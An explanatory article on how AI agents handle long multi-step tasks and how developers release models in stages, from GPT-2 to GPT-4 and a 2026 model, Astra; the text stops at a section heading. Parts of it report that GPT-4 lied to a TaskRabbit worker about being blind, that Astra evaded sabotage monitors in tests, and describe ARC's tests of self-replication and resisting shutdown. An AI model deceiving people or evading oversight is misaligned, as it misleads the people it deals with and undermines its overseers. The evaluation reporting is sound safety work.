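# How far AI agents can carry out long tasks, and how their makers release them in stages

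## What a multi-step task is and what a staged release is

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action. A multi-step task is one that takes many such actions, with later ones depending on earlier ones. In a staged release, a developer makes a model, or one feature of it, available to successively larger groups, deciding before each expansion whether to go ahead. As of late 2026, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that write software, browse the web and operate computers. They release their newest models in stages, based partly on tests of how much a model can do without help.

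### One small job

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, illustrates the loop with a job for Claude Code, its programming agent. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file of login code. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and manages what it sees. It sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model cannot run anything itself, so it replies with a command to run the project's tests. The scaffold executes the command and sends back the output, which shows three failures. Next the model asks to read two files, the faulty code and the tests for it. It then asks to edit the code and to rerun the tests, which all pass. Its last reply reports the fix in one sentence and doesn't request a tool, so the loop ends.

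If a step is one action and its result, the job took five steps. Anthropic counts four "turns", because one reply can hold several actions and the closing message also counts as a turn. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but defines a turn as everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer. Such a turn can contain hundreds of actions, so turn counts from different developers are not comparable.

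Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Verification is easy to overlook because the loop does not depend on it. A run ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the job is finished. In the example, the second test run supplied the evidence that the job was finished. Without it, the model could have written the same closing sentence even if the file was still broken. As Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, rather than its closing message.

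People also set limits in the scaffold. A programmer using Anthropic's toolkit can block particular tools. If the model tries to use a blocked tool, it receives a rejection instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. The programmer can also cap the spending or the number of turns. A cap of two turns would have stopped the login repair before the edit.

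### Steps, tokens and memory

The word "long" can refer to several different properties of agents and their work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, distinguishes three that researchers often conflate. A task's horizon is the number of successive decisions or actions from start to completion. A model's context length is the number of tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word) that it can take into account at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available at a later one.

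Any of these can change without the others changing. The login repair has a short horizon, yet a large file or a test program with long output could add thousands of tokens to the record in a single turn. A job of a thousand steps can fit in a small context window if the scaffold keeps summarising what has happened, though the summaries may lose a detail that matters. A system with a very large window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. Storing a user's preferences between brief chats counts as long-term memory, even if the system never does a long task.

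People confuse the three partly because the loop ties them together. Codex sends the model the whole record again at every call, with the latest result at the end, so the record grows with each step. The total amount of text sent over a conversation grows roughly with the square of its length, though Bolin explains that reusing earlier computation keeps the computation needed to run the model closer to linear. When the record nears the limit of the window, the scaffold performs compaction, replacing the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold adds to every request. That file remains after the session ends, as does a saved session record, from which a user can resume the work with its full context. Both are memory in the survey's sense, and neither changes the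 model.

The number of steps in a task can also differ substantially from the time a person would need, so *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring how reliably agents work, keeps expected tool calls separate from human time. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. A later section explains how researchers estimate it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, also defines what counts as one task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task, because each repair can expose a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

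### Why length makes a task harder

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the job. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time.

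In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen rate *s*. The length is the logarithm of *s* divided by the logarithm of *p*. For a 50% chance of success, that gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, the length is close to inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the errors roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the permissible length by about two thirds.

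Both assumptions fail for real agents, so the calculation is only a baseline. Agents can notice mistakes and correct them. If the first edit to the login code had been wrong, the tests would have kept failing and the model would have had another try. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors before they do harm has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Agents can also do worse than the baseline. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy per step fell as a run went on. A later section covers this and other failure patterns.

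Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the baseline directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They built simulated web services and gave 19 models jobs on them, first as single subtasks and then in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the baseline predicts that it would pass about 35% of the 20-subtask chains. It passed 72.7%. For all the models pooled, the predicted pass rate was 41% and the actual rate was 74%, excluding two services whose longest chains no model completed.

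Part of that gap comes from the grading. A chain's grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that the outcome depends on, so an agent can skip or fail some of the middle subtasks without penalty. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains took a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that copes with the early parts of a service tends to cope with the rest. Their data do not show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The models still did worse on chains than on single subtasks, of which they passed 93%.

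### The stages of a release

Ability at long tasks matters for release decisions because a model that can carry a job from goal to result no longer needs a skilled person at each step, whether the job is fixing a bug or breaking into a network. An agent's errors or unauthorised actions can also do damage for longer before anyone looks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability, "Critical", depends on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

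Access to a model ranges from use inside the developer's company to files that anyone can download. This section divides that range into the six stages below, though developers may skip some or combine two. The next section covers another way to divide it, Irene Solaiman's gradient of release.

| Stage | Who has the model | What the developer can observe | What it can restrict | What it can take back |
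|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Complete runs, including the model's written reasoning | Tools, network access, the training itself | The model and all access to it |
| Outside testers | Named evaluators | Use of its servers, and the testers' reports | Who tests, which version, for how long | Access, though not what testers have learned |
| Limited preview | Chosen organisations | Use by each known customer | Membership, features, permitted purposes | Access, one customer at a time |
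| Paying tiers | Subscribers and businesses | Use at scale, mostly through automatic monitoring | Features, rates of use, individual accounts | Accounts, features or the whole model, with disruption to customers |
| General access | Anyone who signs up | Use at scale, with less knowledge of who the users are | The same, though a banned user may return under another name | The same, with disruption to more people |
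| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Little beyond downloads and public reports | Nothing inside a downloaded copy | No copy already downloaded |

In the first five stages, the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on computers the developer controls. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, a developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. These controls depend on nobody stealing the weights. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, to help secure the model's development.

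Internal use counts as a stage because an agent with tools can cause harm before any customer has it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy tying capability thresholds to safeguards, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides internal use into research in sealed-off environments and deployment to staff under close monitoring. For Astra, the company introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. It tests whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits. The company also monitored full runs, including the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors on sabotage tasks when testers told it to try.

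Outside testers need time as well as access. METR, which evaluates some models before they are public, launches about 1,000 runs to measure a model's time horizon and typically needs at least one to two weeks, so a shorter testing stage ends before the results can affect the next decision. One reason to continue in stages after testing is to learn from each stage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends staged deployment as a way to fix problems before more people get access and to find out how strict the access rules should be.

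The same paper describes splitting a release by capability, so that vetted users get a version with a dangerous skill and everyone else gets a version without it. One model can then be at two stages of release at once. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside software developers were due to get it within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people defending computer systems.

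A developer can still control individual runs of a hosted model after releasing it to paying customers. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. If the monitor flags a run in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues, while a flagged run that comes through a customer's own software stops. OpenAI acknowledges that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks an agent has been working on for a long time.

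Bolin notes that OpenAI does not store the data of customers who opt for "zero data retention", which leaves less material for a later investigation. Revoking access also does not undo what an agent has already done, such as editing code, sending an email or discovering a security flaw.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly loses control over how the model is used. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools as an agent and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. The developer can stop offering the download or publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes relying on the platforms that distribute models, which can check identities and monitor use, and on techniques for tracing a modified model back to its source, although tracing a copy does not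 disable it.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* says that published weights let people run models privately on their own machines, adapt them to neglected languages, reproduce research and audit models independently. It would withhold weights only for the most capable tier of systems. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that checks before an open release are important because the release can't be undone. A developer can host a model first, then use what it learns from that period to decide whether to publish the weights.

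## The first staged releases, 2019 to 2022

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 had no tools, and METR later put its time horizon at about two seconds. Release decisions in this period therefore concerned what people might do with generated text, not actions a model might take. Many arguments about staging date from the GPT-2 release.

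### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use language models such as GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, scams and abusive posts. AI laboratories usually published their trained models, but OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

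OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it put out the second version. The versions differed in number of parameters, or weights, and the larger ones wrote coherent text more easily.

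| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

For the May release, OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million version (which it then labelled 345 million). It also considered how much human effort misuse would take, how people were using the smallest version, and the demand for beneficial uses. It shared the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security, and published a large set of text samples from all four sizes so others could study detection and bias.

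By August, four research institutions were studying both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors could still identify the model's text after fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen kind of text.

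Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a disinformation team might, so the 72% reflects GPT-2 with a human choosing from its output. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, it wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

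The credibility scores in the table also come from Cornell. OpenAI cited the small gain from the 774-million version to the full model, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. The gain from the 355-million version to the full model was 0.84 points. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it could approve a large increase in risk through a series of small ones.

In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s and did worse on fine-tuned models. To see why 95% is too low, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right about 95% of each kind. The detector catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. At 99.9% accuracy,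 about ten in eleven flags would be correct.

In November OpenAI released a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by the full model, and said it needed to be combined with human judgement and information about where a text came from. The Middlebury researchers had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone was doing it.

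### The case against withholding, and OpenAI's replies

Critics first accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, and the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that reporters had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Many headlines had already called GPT-2 too dangerous to release when OpenAI's representatives replied that they had never meant to present it as known to be dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* (2019). They said they were unsure that it was safe and were concerned about text generators in general.

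Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in a blog post that OpenAI's concern might be sincere, but that the company also had a habit of overselling its work. His main objection was that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance. He expected any of dozens of laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two, in which case withholding GPT-2 would achieve nothing.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy suits only some dangerous technologies. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but Zhang expected that knowing about generated text would make people harder to fool, as knowing about photo editing does. He also warned that if other laboratories followed OpenAI in withholding models, researchers could no longer check one another's claims or build on one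 another's models. If OpenAI still wanted to delay the release, he thought it should commit to a date.

Zhang also thought there was little evidence of danger. OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about unicorns, gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and he saw nothing in the samples that a malicious user could directly exploit. A correction to his article weakens this point, because he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and the right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen examples. The magazine also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

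Whether delaying a model's release helps depends partly on whom the delay stops. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. The model was about ten times the size of its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but many people who might build defences could not. Howard also compared immediate release to publishing a software flaw before anyone has had time to fix it, and he did not know whether delaying or releasing immediately was worse.

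His estimate was close. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University described a copy of the full-size model that took about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling did much of the work. The team released the copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Connor Leahy also trained a model of that size, but reported in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019) that it performed significantly worse than GPT-2 despite a nearly identical design.

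Gokaslan and Cohen released their copy partly because large language models were the best available tools for recognising text from similar models. OpenAI's own results supported this reasoning, as detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate and robust. OpenAI had partly met this need by sharing samples and giving partners access, but researchers without a partnership could not generate new text from the full model or fine-tune it.

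OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others released larger models, saying it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that developers of far more powerful systems would need precedents, and that OpenAI had to create some. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, saw little use in staging a model so easy to copy but thought the precedent might matter. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body that OpenAI belonged to, called the release "a useful experiment".

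### What nine months could establish

The release had some success as a test of procedure. Outside researchers studied a model before the public had it, and OpenAI used their measurements in its decisions. Other organisations adopted similar plans, including the Allen Institute for AI, which did so for Grover, its news-article generator. The release also showed that a delay was possible. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none published a full-size model until the Brown students did, about six months after the announcement, which was longer than Lipton had predicted.

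The release could not show that staging prevented harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the model was never very dangerous, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that nobody noticed the misuse. No similar model had been released all at once for comparison. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It reported its findings just after releasing the largest version, so they included almost nothing about the effects of the full release.

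The episode also didn't test how OpenAI would respond to bad news. The company said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but it completed every stage. If serious misuse had appeared, OpenAI could have withheld the next larger version, but it couldn't have recalled versions it had already released.

### Staging by access

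With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI stopped releasing successively larger files. It kept the model on its own servers and let approved developers send it text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. OpenAI could now add users without giving anyone a copy of the model.

Gilbane's *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface* (2020) reports that OpenAI began with a private trial because it could not foresee every consequence. The company promised to end access for uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation, and planned to build tools that gave users more control over the model's output. The first users included the discussion site Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which had already studied GPT-2.

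The API was also OpenAI's first commercial product, and OpenAI said it was selling access partly because it needed funding. Keeping the weights private therefore served both safety and revenue, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access. It also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

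OpenAI kept the waiting list until November 2021, about 17 months after the launch. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start at once, which OpenAI attributed to progress with its safeguards. These safeguards included a free filter for detecting abusive content, reviews of developers' applications before launch and monitoring for misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021). The decision to widen access depended on whether OpenAI's controls could cope with more users of the same model, rather than on how much more persuasive the next model was, as with GPT-2.

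OpenAI moved faster with DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) lists the stages of the release. In April 2022 the company admitted 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and in May it began adding 1,000 people a week. In July it introduced paid use and opened the system to more than a million people. By September, when it dropped the waiting list, 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day.

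The July expansion was a far larger step than the ones before it. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have needed about 19 years to admit a million users. A trial with a few thousand people can expose common faults but may miss rare abuses that appear only among a million users. According to *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), DALL-E had more than three million users by November, when OpenAI let developers build it into their own products.

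### Solaiman's gradient of release

By then developers were releasing models in so many ways that "open" and "closed" no longer described the options well. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI before moving to the AI company Hugging Face, proposed a six-level scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). She based it on systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

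| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive releases over a set period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Access for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
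| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Outsiders can audit and study the systems lower in the table more thoroughly, but developers have less control over how those systems are used. Solaiman weighed the risk of misuse against the concentration of power. When systems are closed, a few wealthy companies decide what they are for, whose values they reflect and who may examine them. Far more people can find faults in an open system, but more people can also misuse it.

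The second level, staged release, doesn't quite fit with the others, because it describes how access changes over time and they describe the access itself. OpenAI made every stage of GPT-2 downloadable, but took DALL-E 2 through several stages without releasing its weights. Solaiman classified systems by their original method of release and noted that GPT-2 might now count as downloadable.

Solaiman's timeline shows that developers commonly released language models openly before GPT-2 and restricted them more often afterwards, especially large companies with powerful models. Zhang had feared this shift, but the timeline cannot show that GPT-2 caused it. Solaiman suggested that more capable models may have needed more care, and also pointed to how many large companies had become able to build them.

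Solaiman treated gating, the choice of who may use a system, as a separate decision from the form of access. A developer can restrict an API to approved customers or offer downloads only to approved researchers. Either restriction can be bypassed, since customers can share passwords and researchers can pass on files. In 2022, Stability AI tried to combine the two forms of access by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after hosting began.

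## The first agents and the first tests of long work, 2023 to 2024

Earlier models such as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 only produced text or images. In 2023 developers began connecting language models to search engines, code and websites so the models could act on what they found. Researchers built the first tests of whether these agents could finish realistic tasks. The agents failed at most of the tasks, even though a typical web or desktop task took a person about two minutes or less. Developers still began to consider, before releasing a model, what it might do on its own.

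### Reasoning and acting in turn

Researchers already knew that models often answered better if they wrote out their reasoning first, a method known as chain of thought. But a model that only reasons cannot look anything up, and may build on a fact it has invented. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had the model alternate between reasoning and action. The model writes a thought and then a command, a program runs the command and adds the result to the record of the task so far, and the model writes its next thought. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it stays in the record and can guide later actions.

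Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model three commands for answering factual questions. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, another found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and the third submitted an answer. The model learned the format from a few worked examples in its instructions, without retraining. These commands were an early, simple form of tool calling.

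ReAct's gains varied by task. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, it scored 27.4%, slightly below reasoning alone (29.4%) and above acting alone (25.7%). It beat both methods at checking factual claims. Its largest gains came in longer interactive tasks, where it outperformed specially trained systems by 34 percentage points in a text-based game and by 10 points on a simulated shopping site.

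Yao and colleagues also read a sample of wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it used ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, in which the model frequently got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for ReAct's success. In its experiments, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even using synonyms in the examples could reduce it. Alternating thoughts with actions did not produce the gains. These results weaken the case for written thoughts, but not for the loop itself.

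OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, its report on the risks of the model released in March 2023, shows the same format in use. An outside tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the chemical literature, looking up and modifying molecules, and placing orders, then asked for a purchasable compound similar to a leukaemia drug. When the modification tool rejected a compound's name because it accepted only structures written in a standard notation, the model wrote that it needed the notation and called the look-up tool to get it. The tester found purchasable alternatives, and OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

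### Why AutoGPT got stuck

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a games and software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* explains that a user gave the program a goal, and it used OpenAI's models to split the goal into subtasks and work through them without further prompting. The design was simple. Each agent had an initial prompt, a set of actions, a history of messages and a workspace for files and programs, according to Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, by an investor who read the code.

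Chatterjee reported in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* that many developers found AutoGPT unfit for real products. It could loop for long periods without producing anything. A Sequoia Capital article gave several reasons for these problems. The model was poor at recognising when to step back from a failing subtask, and it sometimes invented a step and then got too little outside feedback to correct itself. Agents also learned little from earlier attempts, because users started a new agent each time.

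Open-ended goals made this worse, because an agent can't check its progress on a goal such as growing a business as quickly as it can rerun a failing test on a program. Loops could also waste money. At GPT-4's launch price, a call that filled its standard context window of 8,192 tokens cost about 25 cents, so repeating it a hundred times cost about $25.

### Three benchmarks and their first scores

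To measure progress, researchers needed realistic tasks that a program could grade. Three benchmarks from this period became standard. Agents now score far higher on them, as a later section describes.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the grader checks | Best first score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (July 2023) | 812 | The answer, or the state of the website | 14.41% (GPT-4) | 78.24% |
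| SWE-bench (October 2023) | 2,294 | Whether the software's tests pass | 1.96% (Claude 2) | None, but every task has a human fix |
| OSWorld (April 2024) | 369 | Files, settings and other results on the computer | 12.24% (GPT-4) | 72.36% |

For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept changes that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also edited the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. A model receives the issue report and the code as it stood before the fix. It gets no credit unless its own change passes every test that the human fix made pass, as well as others that check that nothing else has broken.

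One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such repairs, the report and the files that the human fix had changed. The input was 20,882 tokens long.

SWE-Llama edited the right function, but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The human fix checked the setting first. One of the tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. That test failed, so the task counted as a failure. Someone judging the model's change by the bug report alone could easily have accepted it.

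SWE-bench's first scores came from models working without an agent loop. A search program chose files by matching words, and the model wrote a change in a single attempt, without running any code. At one common input size, the search found none of the files needed in almost half the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the needed files, Claude 2's score rose only to 4.8%, so finding the code was just part of the difficulty.

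SWE-agent, released in 2024, gave the model an interface for working on the code as an agent, according to *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024). *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists three faults in the benchmark: vague issue reports, software that was hard to set up, and tests so specific that they could reject a valid fix. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified, on which an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% in October 2024. Part of the difference from Claude 2's 1.96% is due to the change of tasks and the switch to agents, rather than to better models.

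For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing an online store. They hosted the sites themselves, which let them reset everything between runs. They wrote 241 task templates and filled in the details to make 812 tasks. For questions, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, sometimes using GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same. For other tasks, a program inspects the site. If the task is to ask a forum "whether I need a car in NYC", the program checks that the latest post is in the New York forum and contains the words "a car in NYC". It doesn't check whether the post asks the question, so a post claiming that nobody needs a car in NYC would also pass.

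Some WebArena tasks can't be completed, and Zhou and colleagues at first told the model to stop if it judged a task impossible. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing this instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, but it recognised fewer of the impossible tasks. GPT-4 was also inconsistent across versions of the same task, completing every version for only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues analysed.

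The human score came from five computer science students, who attempted 170 tasks and averaged 110 seconds per task. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites their 78% success rate as a sign that many WebArena tasks cannot be done, and uses a checked subset of 165 instead. Some tasks may well be faulty, but the human score is weak evidence of that. Zhou and colleagues attributed half of the students' failures to misread instructions and incomplete work. In a separate test, people completed 88% of the 100 WebArena tasks another team gave them.

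*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) moved the test from the browser to a whole computer. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can restore to a saved state. Its tasks involve spreadsheets, email, image editing and other programs, and often start partway through a job. The benchmark has 134 grading functions, which check, for instance, whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies or produced the right table. Students who had not used the software before needed a median of 112 seconds per task.

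GPT-4 got its 12.24% using a text description of the screen. With screenshots alone, no model exceeded 5.8%. The models clicked in the wrong places, repeated actions and could not handle unexpected windows. No model reached 8% on tasks involving several programs, while people did about as well on these as on the other tasks. Xie and colleagues stopped each run after 15 steps, which they considered enough for most tasks.

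### GPT-4 and the tests of autonomous action

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC put the model in a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It wanted to test whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could make more money, copy itself and become harder to shut down. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up another language model on a new server. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the overall goal.

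The tests had serious gaps. ARC could not fine-tune the model for the tasks, and it never had access to the final version, which had a longer context window and was better at some kinds of problem-solving. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released the model before either had happened.

The card also describes a now-famous episode in which GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

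ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help GPT-4 had. The instructions told it to hire a person and supplied a false name. A researcher operated the browser for it and, when it got stuck, replaced its reasoning with a hint to go back to the worker. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but the puzzle expired before it could submit the solution, and the researcher ended the run. The episode is evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone without being told to, but much weaker evidence that it could complete such a job alone. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) later tested four simple agents they had built, intervening only to get past refusals and not to help agents that were stuck.

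OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before the launch, and more than 50 outside experts had tested the model. It took this time partly because it feared setting off a race in which developers cut corners on safety. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk, and OpenAI published their forecast but did not delay the launch further.

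GPT-4's text features went first to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers on a waiting list. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that it would admit developers gradually to balance capacity with demand, so the waiting list was at least partly a response to a shortage of computing power.

### Holding back image input

GPT-4 could also accept images, but OpenAI kept that feature in a research preview with one partner, Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind people and people with low vision. OpenAI was running further safety tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unveils new GPT-4 language model that allows ChatGPT to 'see'*. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 people tried the feature in the app between March and early August 2023, and that the test group had grown to 16,000 by September. More than a thousand other testers had access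 for three months during the year. OpenAI announced the wider release on 25 September.

Early users found problems that matter in daily life. One reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that wasn't there. Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions or crossing the street. Testers noticed fewer and milder errors as the trial went on, though this was their impression, not a measurement.

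They also asked for descriptions of people's faces, which OpenAI had been wary of offering. OpenAI began designing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. It trained the model to refuse requests to identify people, and in internal tests the model refused more than 98% of the time. This is better evidence for staged release than the GPT-2 release, because what OpenAI learned from a small group affected what it offered to a larger one.

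The second card was less thorough about autonomy. OpenAI reused the earlier assessment of self-replication, reasoning that image input did not meaningfully change the risk. Yet CAPTCHAs had held up ARC's agent partly because it could not see them. OpenAI tested the new model on CAPTCHAs separately and noted that solving them would let AI systems use services meant for people.

### Computer use as a public beta

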